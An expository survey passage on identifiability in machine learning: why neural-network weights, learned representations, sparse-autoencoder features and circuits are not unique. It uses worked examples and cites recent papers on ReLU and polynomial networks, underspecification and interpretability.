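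Mao and Zheng (2020), in *Structural Regularization*, use economic structure more loosely. They fit a flexible statistical model with a penalty for departing from the predictions of a structural one. In simulated auctions and markets, this gave much better predictions under new conditions than purely statistical models did, even when the structural model rested on the false assumption that people were perfectly rational. But the fitted model largely loses its structural interpretation, so researchers cannot use it to calculate, for example, how much a policy would benefit consumers.

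### Networks trained on simulated data

For some structural models, simulating data is easy but estimating the parameters is hard. One example is a model of online shoppers who decide which products to inspect before buying. There are so many possible sequences of searches and purchases that calculating the probability of any one of them takes a very large number of simulations. Wei and Jiang (2024), in *Estimating Parameters of Structural Models Using Neural Networks*, train a neural network to estimate the parameters directly from the data.

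A researcher can use a network to estimate r in the price equation from the Lucas example, p(t) = r × p(t−1) + e(t). The researcher draws thousands of values of r, simulates a price series for each, and summarises each series with a few statistics, such as the correlation between successive years. The researcher then trains the network to estimate r from these statistics. Given the same statistics from the real data, the trained network returns an estimate of r and a measure of its accuracy. The network's weights are used only to estimate r, and the price equation remains the description of how prices behave.

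In simulations of the shopping model, Wei and Jiang's estimates were more accurate than those of the usual method over a wide range of computing times, especially short ones. Adding uninformative statistics did little harm, because the network could learn to ignore them. Wei and Jiang expect little benefit from their method for models whose probabilities are easy to calculate.

With enough simulated datasets, the network's estimate approaches the average of the parameter values that could have produced the observed statistics, weighted by how plausible each one is. The network therefore cannot solve an identification problem. If demand slopes of −2 and −1 produce the same statistics and are equally common in the simulations, the network will return −1.5. The measure of accuracy should reveal this ambiguity, but not an error in the model. A network trained only on simulated shoppers will return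 parameters for real ones even if they shop completely differently.

### Where flexible learners help and harm

*Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?* (Hogg and Villar, 2024) discusses a similar division of labour in physics and astronomy. Machine-learning researchers judge a model by how well it predicts data not used to train it, while natural scientists mostly want to know about things they cannot observe directly, such as the interior of the Sun. Hogg and Villar note that Ptolemy's model of the planets predicted their positions as well as Kepler's, but scientists preferred Kepler's because it fitted with other ideas about how the world works.

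Hogg and Villar write that large scientific projects mostly need machine learning for practical tasks, such as deciding in a fraction of a second which particle collisions to record. They also consider it valuable in causal inference, where a flexible learner can model things that affect the data but are not of interest, such as light from foreground objects or the calibration of an instrument. In these cases the most flexible model can be the most cautious choice, because a rigid model's errors could bias the estimate of the quantity that scientists care about. The functions g and m have the same role in double machine learning.

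In "Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?", Hogg and Villar identify two uses of machine learning that cause serious bias. One is replacing a physical simulation with a faster learned imitation. They argue that this amplifies confirmation bias, which could happen if researchers rerun the full simulation only when the imitation gives a surprising result. The other is using a regression to label a large dataset and then analysing the labels together as if they were measurements. Suppose astronomers predict the ages of stars from noisy spectra, and the noise is as large as the real variation in age. The most accurate predictor moves each star's age halfway towards the average of the training data. If that average is 5 billion years and every star in a cluster is 9 billion years old, the predicted ages will average 7 billion. Each prediction is reasonable on its own, but averaging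 thousands of them removes most of the random error and leaves the estimate 2 billion years too low.

Farrell and colleagues face a similar problem when they average a quantity calculated from the network's outputs over all customers, so they add a correction based on the network's errors, as in the formula for the reading course. The correction moved their estimate of expected profit outside the confidence interval they would have reported without it. They could calculate this correction because they knew whether each customer had applied for a loan. By contrast, astronomers who have predicted ages for millions of stars usually know the true ages of only a few.

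## Why the weights of a neural network are not unique

Unlike the network in the lending example, most networks contain no economic formula that gives some of their outputs a meaning, so anyone looking for a meaningful parameter has to look among the *weights*, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. This search can fail for three separate reasons. The data may not determine which function the network should compute, and the function may not determine the weights. Even someone who knew the function and the weights exactly might not be able to infer the mechanism that produced the data.

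### One slope and many pairs of weights

The smallest example is a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. The hidden unit multiplies the input x by a weight a, and the output multiplies the result by a weight b:

y = a × b × x

Suppose the best-fitting slope in the population is 6. The data then determine the function, y = 6x, but every pair of weights with a × b = 6 computes it. The pairs (3, 2), (60, 0.1) and (−1, −6) give the same prediction for every x, so no amount of data can distinguish between them.

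Which pair the network ends up with depends on where training starts. *Gradient descent*, the standard training method, repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. If x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, half the average squared error is (ab − 6)²/2 plus a constant. With tiny steps, the weights then change at these rates:

da/dt = (6 − ab) × b

db/dt = (6 − ab) × a

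The rate of change of a² is 2a times the first line, and that of b² is 2b times the second. Both equal 2ab(6 − ab), so a² − b² never changes during training. If both weights start at 1, the difference is 0 and both weights end at √6, or about 2.45. If they start at 2.25 and 0.25, the difference is 5 and the weights end at 3 and 2, because 9 − 4 = 5 and 3 × 2 = 6.

With larger steps, this rule holds only approximately. At a step size of 0.1, the first step from (2.25, 0.25) reduces the difference from 5 to about 3.5, so the step size affects the final weights too.

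The weights also depend on the data, because the best-fitting slope of 6 is a predictive parameter of the population. In a population with a best-fitting slope of 8, training from (2.25, 0.25) would give weights of about 3.30 and 2.43. Someone who compared two trained networks weight by weight could not tell whether a difference came from the data, the starting point or the step size.

### Reordering and rescaling

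Larger networks have the same ambiguity in every hidden unit. A common type of unit is the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Take a network with two of them:

y = 2 × ReLU(3x − 6) + 5 × ReLU(x + 1)

Swapping the two units changes the list of weights but not the sum. The units in a layer of 1,024 can be ordered in 1,024! ways, a number with 2,640 digits. We can also rescale each unit, because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) for any positive c. For example, dividing the first unit's incoming weight and bias by 3 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 3 turns 2 × ReLU(3x − 6) into 6 × ReLU(x − 2), which is the same function.

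Other kinds of unit have other symmetries. The S-shaped function tanh satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the signs of a tanh unit's incoming and outgoing weights does not change the network's output. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) reports that, under certain known conditions, reordering units and flipping signs are the only ambiguities in tanh networks.

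Rescaling can distort measurements that researchers take from the weights. Some researchers have treated a flat minimum as a sign that a network will predict well on new data. At a flat minimum, the error rises slowly as the weights move away from their trained values. In the a × b network, the curvature of the error at the minimum is a² + b². This is 13 for the pair (3, 2) and about 3,600 for (60, 0.1), although both networks make the same predictions. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) cites a 2017 result by Laurent Dinh and colleagues that rescaling a ReLU network can increase this curvature without limit.

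### When the function determines the weights

Reordering and rescaling would be a minor nuisance if they were the only ambiguities, because researchers could agree on a standard order and scale. But ReLU networks can have others. For example:

ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) = ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) + 1

Both sides equal 2 at x = 2, and they agree everywhere else. Each unit on the right is active exactly where its counterpart on the left is inactive, and no reordering or positive rescaling turns one side into the other. The two sides agree only because the slopes inside the units on the left, 1 and −1, sum to zero. If the second unit were ReLU(1 − 1.1x), reversing both units would leave an extra −0.1x that the constant could not absorb.

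*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) studies when such hidden ambiguities are absent. A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces that meet at creases. A unit in the first hidden layer makes a straight crease where it switches on. A unit in the second layer makes a crease that bends where it crosses one from the first layer. The bends therefore show which layer each crease comes from, and the change in slope at a crease gives information about the weights. Since 2019, several groups have built algorithms that query a network with chosen inputs and use these creases to reconstruct its weights, up to reordering and rescaling.

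The theorem covers every layered ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two. Each has an *open* region of weight space where the function determines the weights up to reordering and positive rescaling. Open means that if one setting of the weights is in the region, all sufficiently similar settings are too. "Most" in the title refers to architectures, not to weights. Nobody knows how large the region is, so the theorem does not show that a typical trained network lies in it. The theorem also assumes that we know the function at every input, and it is not known whether finite data would be enough.

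Grillo and Montúfar prove that, for many networks with two or more hidden layers, the weights can remain ambiguous even when the network needs every unit. In their construction, no unit can be removed without changing the function, but two units in the last hidden layer are active for every input, so they behave like linear units, with outputs u and v. We can replace v with v + 0.1u and adjust the output layer to subtract the surplus. Any other small multiple of u would also work, so infinitely many sets of weights compute the same function.

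For *polynomial networks*, in which each unit raises its input to a fixed power, the results cover almost all weights instead of an unknown share of them. In *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) call a network *globally identifiable* if, for almost all weights, only one set of weights produces the network's function, and *finitely identifiable* if only finitely many sets do. The table compares the results for both kinds of network. These definitions and the table count sets of weights that differ only by reordering and rescaling as the same.

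| Network | Main conditions | Weights that compute the same function | Where this holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, any depth | Input and hidden layers at least 2 wide | One set | An open region of weight space |
| ReLU, at least two hidden layers | All layers at least 2 wide, last hidden layer at least 4 | Infinitely many sets, even with no spare units | Another open region |
| Polynomial, one hidden layer | Power high enough for the layer widths | One set | Almost all weights |
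| Polynomial, deeper | Layers never widen, or powers are high enough | Finitely many sets | Almost all weights |

In the last row, squaring is enough if the layers never widen, except that a network with a single output may need cubes in its last hidden layer. For other widths, a power of at least 2d − 1 in each hidden layer of d units is enough, so a power of 7 is enough for a layer of four units. These figures apply to networks without constant terms whose input and hidden layers are at least two wide. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that the deeper networks are globally identifiable too.

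Adding units to a network can remove this uniqueness. Usevich and colleagues show that if a polynomial network can compute a function, adding one unit to any hidden layer gives infinitely many ways to compute it. The same happens in ReLU networks, where we can split 6 × ReLU(x − 2) between two identical units with outgoing weights of 4 and 2, 5 and 1, or any other pair that adds up to 6. The uniqueness theorems are therefore of little help with a large trained network that has more units than it needs to compute its function.

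### Equal functions with different internals

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much a network's weights and hidden activations can vary while its predictions stay the same. They studied linear networks with many inputs, hidden units and outputs, in which matrices W₁ and W₂ replace the numbers a and b. If Q is any invertible matrix, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged, because Q and its inverse cancel. But it changes the activations of the hidden units, and with enough hidden units these can take almost any form. For a network that had learned where items belong in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose weights that gave perfect answers but arranged the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant.

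Some of these networks are more robust to noise than others. In the a × b network, noise in the input affects the output only through the product ab, so pairs of weights with the same product are equally robust to it. But if independent noise with a small variance s² is added to each weight, the average squared error rises by about s²(a² + b²), which is smallest when a and b are equal.

Braun and colleagues prove the general version. Requiring a network to be robust to noise in its inputs restricts the function it computes but leaves its hidden activations almost arbitrary. The activations on the training data are determined, up to a rotation or reflection, if the network must be robust to noise in its weights. Choosing the smallest weights that solve the task has a similar effect.

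Training may favour such solutions even without an explicit penalty. If a and b start at 0.01 and 0.02, a² − b² is only −0.0003, so both weights end very close to 2.45.

Nonlinear networks have the same freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then changed its weights until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images together looked like a picture of two elephants, without changing its answer for any training image. This took a deliberate search, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such weights. It does show that a network's internal activations can't be inferred from its answers alone.

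### Counting parameters in a singular model

Much of classical statistics assumes that the error has a single lowest point and rises in every direction from it, like a bowl. The error of the a × b network is more like a valley, because it stays at its minimum along the curve ab = 6. Statisticians call a model *singular* if some small changes to its parameters have, to a first approximation, no effect on its predictions. *Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes such models by how much of the parameter space has an error close to the minimum.

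This changes how heavily a Bayesian comparison of models penalises complexity. The usual approximation gives a model with d parameters and n observations a penalty of (d/2) × log n, which is log n for the two parameters a and b. But only their product affects the predictions, so the correct penalty is half that, the same as for a model with one parameter. Singular learning theory replaces d/2 with a *learning coefficient*, which can be much smaller than d/2 in a large network.

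Grillo and Montúfar count the independent ways in which a network's function can change. For the ReLU architectures in their theorem, this is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 parameters, counting both weights and constants, but its function can change in only 10 independent ways.

The size of the region around the minimum also depends on the function being learned. If a and b both lie between −10 and 10, the region where ab is within 0.01 of zero is about 3.6 times as large as the region where it is within 0.01 of 6. With a margin of 0.0001, it is about 5.3 times as large. Someone who initially considered all these weights equally plausible would therefore lean towards a slope of zero rather than 6 if both fitted the data equally well.

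### Unique weights without a meaning

Setting a = 1 in the a × b network makes the weight b unique, but b is then only the best-fitting slope. If we train the network to predict quantity from price in the fruit market, b will mix the buyers' and growers' responses, as the regression slope did.

The assumption that growers' wage costs do not directly affect buyers, which identified the demand slope, is a claim about the market and could be false. Setting a = 1 is a convention that involves no assumption about the market, so it cannot be false. The theorems on ReLU and polynomial networks likewise place conditions on the widths of layers and the type of unit, not on where the data came from.

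Uniqueness also holds only within a chosen architecture. Usevich and colleagues note that removing spare units from one polynomial network could produce two different smaller networks, each with identifiable weights. Researchers choose the architecture, and it need not resemble the process that generated the data.

Even within one architecture, two networks can compute the same function through different steps. Usevich and colleagues give an example with inputs x₁ and x₂ and two outputs:

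(x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)²

One network squares each input, takes the sum and difference of the squares, and squares both results. The other starts by squaring x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. It combines these squares into x₁² + x₂² and 2x₁x₂, squares both, and subtracts the second square from the first to get the second output. If a physical process worked in one of these two ways, we could not tell which, even with perfect knowledge of its inputs and outputs. Exact coincidences like this are rare among all possible weights, but real mechanisms may have exact symmetries, so such coincidences could be more common in practice.

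### Different functions that fit equally well

In the a × b network, the choice between weights that fit equally well never affects a prediction, but it can when the data don't determine the function. Suppose a model predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example. If the best fit has w₁ + w₂ = 6, the weights (3, 3), (6, 0) and (10, −4) fit equally well. But for a new case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, they predict 3, 6 and 10. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) proves more generally that the total input a single unit receives across the data determines its weights only in the directions along which the data vary.

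D'Amour and colleagues named this problem *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. One of their examples is an epidemic model in which each infected person infects others at a rate of β per day and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so early case counts determine only that difference.

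For instance, β = 0.4 with D = 5 and β = 0.3 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.2, and cases double every three and a half days. But the standard model puts the share of people infected at the peak at

1 − (1 + log(βD)) / (βD)

where log is the natural logarithm. The peak is 15% in the first case and 30% in the second. A hospital that planned its beds from the early case counts alone would have no basis for choosing between them.

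D'Amour and colleagues found similar behaviour in neural networks. They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet fifty times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random parts of training. The spread in accuracy between the runs was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test photographs and 2.4 points on pixelated ones. Accuracy on the ordinary test was therefore a poor guide to which network would do best on pixelated images. Copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their seeds also behaved differently on tests outside the training domain. ResNet-50 and BERT are old models, so the differences may be larger or smaller in current ones.

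Braun and colleagues later showed that, in linear networks, the training data leave the function undetermined only in directions that never occur in the inputs, such as the difference between x₁ and x₂ in the example above. Choosing the weights that are most robust to input noise would give (3, 3), because noise in the two inputs adds error in proportion to w₁² + w₂², which is 18 for (3, 3) and 36 for (6, 0). But if only x₁ affects y, the correct weights are (6, 0), and the more robust model will be wrong whenever the inputs differ. A few new observations with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 could reveal the mistake, but no number of observations with x₁ = x₂ could.

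## Whether a network's internal features have a stable meaning

A network's weights are not unique, so researchers who want to interpret it can instead study its *representation*, the internal activations that encode an input. Braun and colleagues showed that the representation can take almost any form without changing the network's answers, but they had to search for such cases deliberately. Ordinary training might still produce much the same representation each time, and that representation might correspond to something in the world.

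Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, treat these as two separate properties. Let f and f′ be the representations from two training runs that both reach the lowest possible error on unlimited data. The representation is *statistically identifiable* if, for every such pair, some simple transformation h gives

‖f(x) − h(f′(x))‖ ≤ ε

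for practically every input x. It is *structurally identifiable* if, for every such run, some simple h gives

‖h(f(x)) − u(x)‖ ≤ ε

where u(x) stands for the hidden factors that generated x. The bars measure distance, and ε is the error one is willing to tolerate. In short, a statistically identifiable representation is consistent, and a structurally identifiable one is also correct.

Suppose a set of pictures shows a square that varies in position p and brightness s, and every training run ends with one unit equal to p + s and another equal to p − s. The representation is statistically identifiable, but neither unit stands for position or brightness, much as the regression of quantity on price in the fruit market was consistent but not correct. Whether the representation is structurally identifiable depends on which transformations count as simple. It is if h may be any linear transformation,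 since h can then recover p and s, but not if h may only reorder units and flip their signs.

### The last layer

The best-known result on consistency comes from Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. It covers models that choose between possible outputs y, such as the next word of a text, with the formula

probability of y = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

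Here f(x) is the last hidden layer's activations, g(y) is a list of learned numbers for the output y, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The sum runs over all possible outputs y′. Most image classifiers and language models have this form.

Suppose two training runs give the same probabilities for every input. If we divide the probability of one word, A, by that of another, B, the denominators cancel. Taking logarithms then gives:

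f′(x) · [g′(A) − g′(B)] = f(x) · [g(A) − g(B)]

If the representation is a single number, and the difference in brackets is 3 in the first run and 1.5 in the second, f′(x) must be twice f(x) for every x. If the representation has M numbers, M suitable pairs of words give M linear equations, and solving them shows that f′(x) is a fixed linear transformation of f(x). This requires at least M + 1 possible outputs whose lists g(y) are sufficiently varied. A language model with tens of thousands of words usually has enough, but a classifier with 64 units in its last hidden layer would need at least 65 classes, so one with ten classes has too few.

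Roeder and colleagues tested the result by measuring how strongly two representations correlate after the best linear match. On a collection of small photographs, the correlation rose with more training data and with larger networks. They also compared four sizes of the language model GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last hidden layers agreed much more closely than three earlier layers. The theorem covers only the last layer, so this difference would be expected if the theorem matters in practice.

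The theorem assumes that the two runs give exactly the same probabilities, but real runs do not. Nelson and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Beatrix Nielsen and colleagues that two language models can give very similar probabilities, by the usual measure, and still have quite different representations. Even an exact linear match does not give individual units a fixed meaning, because a unit that stands for position in one run can correspond to a mixture of position and brightness in another.

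### Earlier layers

To cover earlier layers, Nelson and colleagues split a network into an encoder f, which produces the representation, and a decoder g, which turns it into the output. They assume that every run computes the same outputs. If the decoder preserved all small distances exactly, the outputs would determine how far apart the encoder places any two neighbouring inputs. Two encoders could then differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift. In the a × b network of the previous section, for example, if b could only be 1 or −1, a would have to be 6 or −6.

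Real decoders distort distances. If the decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the theorem bounds the remaining mismatch by a constant times

√(2L + L²)

The bound is about 0.14 for a distortion of 1% and 0.014 for a distortion of 0.01%, so reducing the distortion a hundredfold reduces the bound only tenfold. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the distortion is hard to measure in real networks, but argue that several common training techniques keep it small.

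To undo the remaining rotation, they use *independent component analysis* (ICA), which searches for directions along which the activations vary independently. If the position and brightness of the square are independent and uniformly distributed, p + s and p − s are not independent, because an extreme value of one forces the other to be near the middle of its range. ICA can therefore rotate the representation back to p and s, up to their order and signs. It fails if both factors are normally distributed, because many rotations then give equally independent directions.

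The table shows how closely the representations of separately trained networks matched. Each number is the average distance between two networks' representations after the best transformation of the given kind, as a share of the representation's overall width. ICA is the only one of the four transformations that doesn't require comparing the two networks' activations input by input.

| Network | Reordering | ICA | Rotation | Any linear transformation |
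|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, a language model | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoder, which fills in hidden parts of its input | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

ICA achieved 59% of the best rotation's improvement for the masked autoencoder, but only 25% for Pythia. Even the best linear transformation left the two Pythia models 13% of the width apart, so the theory's exact match only roughly describes real models.

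Showing that consistent features are also correct takes further assumptions. Nelson and colleagues prove that an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it) followed by ICA approximately recovers the hidden factors under three conditions. The autoencoder must rebuild the data perfectly, the factors must be independent and not normally distributed, and the process that generates the data from them must roughly preserve distances. A white square moving across a black picture meets the last condition, because a slight move changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. Like the exclusion restriction for an instrument, these assumptions are claims about the world, and retraining the network cannot test them.

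Researchers scored how far each learned unit encoded only one factor on four image datasets with known factors. Independent component analysis (ICA) raised an ordinary autoencoder's average score from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best of three specialised methods. On the one dataset of real photographs, however, the score rose only from 0.42 to 0.44, while a specialised method reached 0.51. The researchers also used the true factors to choose the training settings, which is impossible when the factors are unknown.

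A more practical test used microscope images of cells, in which differences between laboratory batches can obscure biological ones. Nelson and colleagues trained classifiers to detect whether a particular gene had been disrupted, then tested them on held-out plates of cells. ICA improved the classifiers for all six genes. For MTOR, the score rose from 0.66 to 0.71, compared with 0.68 for a random rotation, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This suggests that ICA partly separated biology from batch effects, but the true factors are unknown, so it is only indirect evidence of structural identifiability.

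### Sparse autoencoders

Individual units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained on the first one's activations. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called *features*, and rebuilds each set of activations as a weighted sum of a few of them. The common TopK version uses only the k features with the largest weights in each sum. Some features have a plausible description, such as "percent symbols after a number". Many researchers hoped that the dictionary would list the concepts the model really uses.

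If a network's internal features have a stable meaning, training a sparse autoencoder on the network again should give the same dictionary of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both used the same 8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. Each feature has one direction that detects it and another that rebuilds the activations. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two dictionaries once with each kind of direction, making the dictionaries as similar as possible each time. They counted a pair as shared if it appeared in both pairings with a *cosine similarity* of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

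Only 42% of the features were shared between runs, and only 30% were shared for a dictionary of 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in no other dictionary. Many of these had good descriptions, so a researcher who trains a single autoencoder probably misses some interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

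*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each were trained on one layer of GPT-2. A feature counted as stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and as unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. Paulo and Belrose may have found less overlap partly because their dictionaries were twice as large and their test was stricter.

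The unstable features mattered less to the model. Removing them did much less damage to the rebuilt activations and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Descriptions of the unstable features mentioned word fragments more often (39%, against 11% for stable features), while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases or grammatical roles. The unstable share fell with longer training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

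The type of autoencoder also makes a difference:

| Type | Average number of active features | Unstable | Stable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total activation | 62 | 0.3% | 81.0% | 83.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 5.3% | 61.9% | 86.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 11.8% | 49.9% | 90.2% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each feature | 93 | 3.8% | 60.2% | 90.2% |

The most stable type rebuilds the activations least accurately, but JumpReLU matches the accuracy of the second TopK version with a third as many unstable features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also finds that stability falls when more features are active. After a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable with k = 64, 56% with k = 128 and almost none with k = 256.

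### Different directions in the same subspace

Features that differ between autoencoders can still reflect real structure in a model's activations. Suppose some of the activations can point in any direction within a plane. One autoencoder might describe the plane with three features at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with features at 60°, 180° and 300°. Positive combinations of either set reach every point in the plane, so both autoencoders recover the same plane. But none of their features match, because the closest features from the two sets are 60° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5.

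Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this can happen using artificial data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared about 25% of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features also occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the subspace they occupied in one run was a good approximation to the subspace from another. However, the effective size of that subspace was about 60% of the full space, compared with about 80% for the stable features. Two subspaces that large would overlap considerably anyway, so the evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the evidence from the artificial data. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises in this way.

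Conclusions about a network may be more reproducible than the features they are based on. *PhysSAE* (2026) examines networks that solve physics equations. Matched features from different autoencoders had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but a measure of how localised causal effects were in the network stayed stable when the network itself was retrained.

Changes to training can make features more stable. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) note in *Aligned Training* that each feature has one direction for detecting it and another for rebuilding the activations, and that ordinary training allows these directions to diverge. They require the dot product of the two directions to equal 1, which is necessary for a single feature to rebuild an activation exactly. With this constraint, separately trained dictionaries for the language model Gemma 2 2B resembled each other more throughout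 training and rebuilt the activations more accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, built a new dictionary from the most reproducible ones and trained it briefly, with almost no loss of accuracy.

Agreement between runs can also be misleading. According to Brzozowski and Chung, an earlier method called archetypal autoencoders seemed stable only because the runs had shared a starting point. Even real stability is only statistical identifiability, because a constraint that narrows the search can make the answer repeatable without making it correct, as setting a = 1 did in the a × b network.

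Testing features for stability catches one kind of error that scoring their descriptions misses. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, most of the stable features disappeared. An automatic procedure still produced descriptions that scored well, so a convincing description is poor evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned.

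### Many circuits, many algorithms

To understand how a network combines its features to reach an answer, some researchers look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and for the algorithm that the circuit carries out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria, using networks small enough to check almost every possibility.

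One network with two hidden layers of three units computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm for XOR combines simpler logical steps, for example "at least one input is 1, but not both". To interpret a unit, researchers divide its activations into those that mean 0 and those that mean 1. Suppose a unit's activation is the sum of the two inputs, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes "at least one" if the dividing line is between 0 and 1, and "both" if the line is between 1 and 2. An interpretation counts as valid only if it also fits the rest of the circuit.

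Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be carried out. They tested these placements with *interchange interventions*, in which a researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some activations with those from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Between them, the two algorithms passed every such test in 159 different placements.

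As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number but still left more than one. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

XOR has only four possible inputs, which place few constraints on an explanation, so these counts are weak evidence of how many explanations a language model would allow. But Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why. They doubt that preferring simpler circuits would solve it, because two completely different circuits may differ in size by only one unit. They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that predicts a network's behaviour and helps people to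 control it may be good enough. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities and make identical predictions.

### When two interpretations are the same

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, without first identifying the algorithm. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

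To test this, they create variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect the behaviour in question. They then check whether a network's representation is closer to its own variant's or to the other network's. If the two networks use the same algorithm, each result should occur about half the time. Their score, *congruity*, is 1 in that case and 0 if a network is always closer to its own variant.

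Researchers wrote six algorithms by hand for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks that implement each one. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so the score also reflects how similar two algorithms are.

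Sun and Toneva then compared real language models on a task in which one of two named people gives something away and the model has to name the recipient. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this and Pythia models another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds more widely, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a large one. But the method cannot determine which of many valid explanations is right, and for these models it relied on the circuits found in the earlier research.

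### Effects inside the network and effects in the world

An interchange intervention measures a real causal effect, because a researcher sets a variable and observes what changes. Causal effects are much easier to measure here than in economics, because the researcher can run the same network twice on the same input with only one activation changed, which rules out hidden common causes. But the intervention measures the effect on the network's output, which may differ from the effect in the world that the network models.

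Suppose a network has learned the best predictor of the river's height at the first station, with one unit for rainfall and one for the gauge reading. The table gives the effect of raising each by one:

| | Effect on the predicted height | Effect on the river |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 1/3 | 1 |
| Gauge reading | 2/3 | 0 |

Both columns are correct. Someone who wants to know why the network issued a flood warning needs the first, and an engineer planning flood defences needs the second. The first column describes the network rather than rivers, so it is stable as long as the weights stay the same. The network will keep giving the gauge a weight of 2/3 even at the second station, where the gauge is worse.

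Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over interventions that can activate "dormant" pathways, which play no part in the network's normal operation. Such an intervention can change the output as predicted and still misrepresent how the network usually works. Defenders of the method replied in part that people can still use its explanations to predict and manipulate the network. That is a reasonable defence if the goal is control, but it does not show that the explanations describe how the network normally works.

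### Accurate predictions and wrong hidden variables

Accurate predictions do not show that a model's internal variables have the right values, even when the designer has named each variable. Steinhardt makes this argument in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, an essay that the AI Alignment Forum reposted in 2018. Suppose a model uses a hidden variable z, such as how much a person values each drink, to explain an outcome y, such as which drink the person buys. The designer fits the model to predict y and then reads off z. If the model is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the true relationship, z can be wrong even when the predictions of y are accurate.

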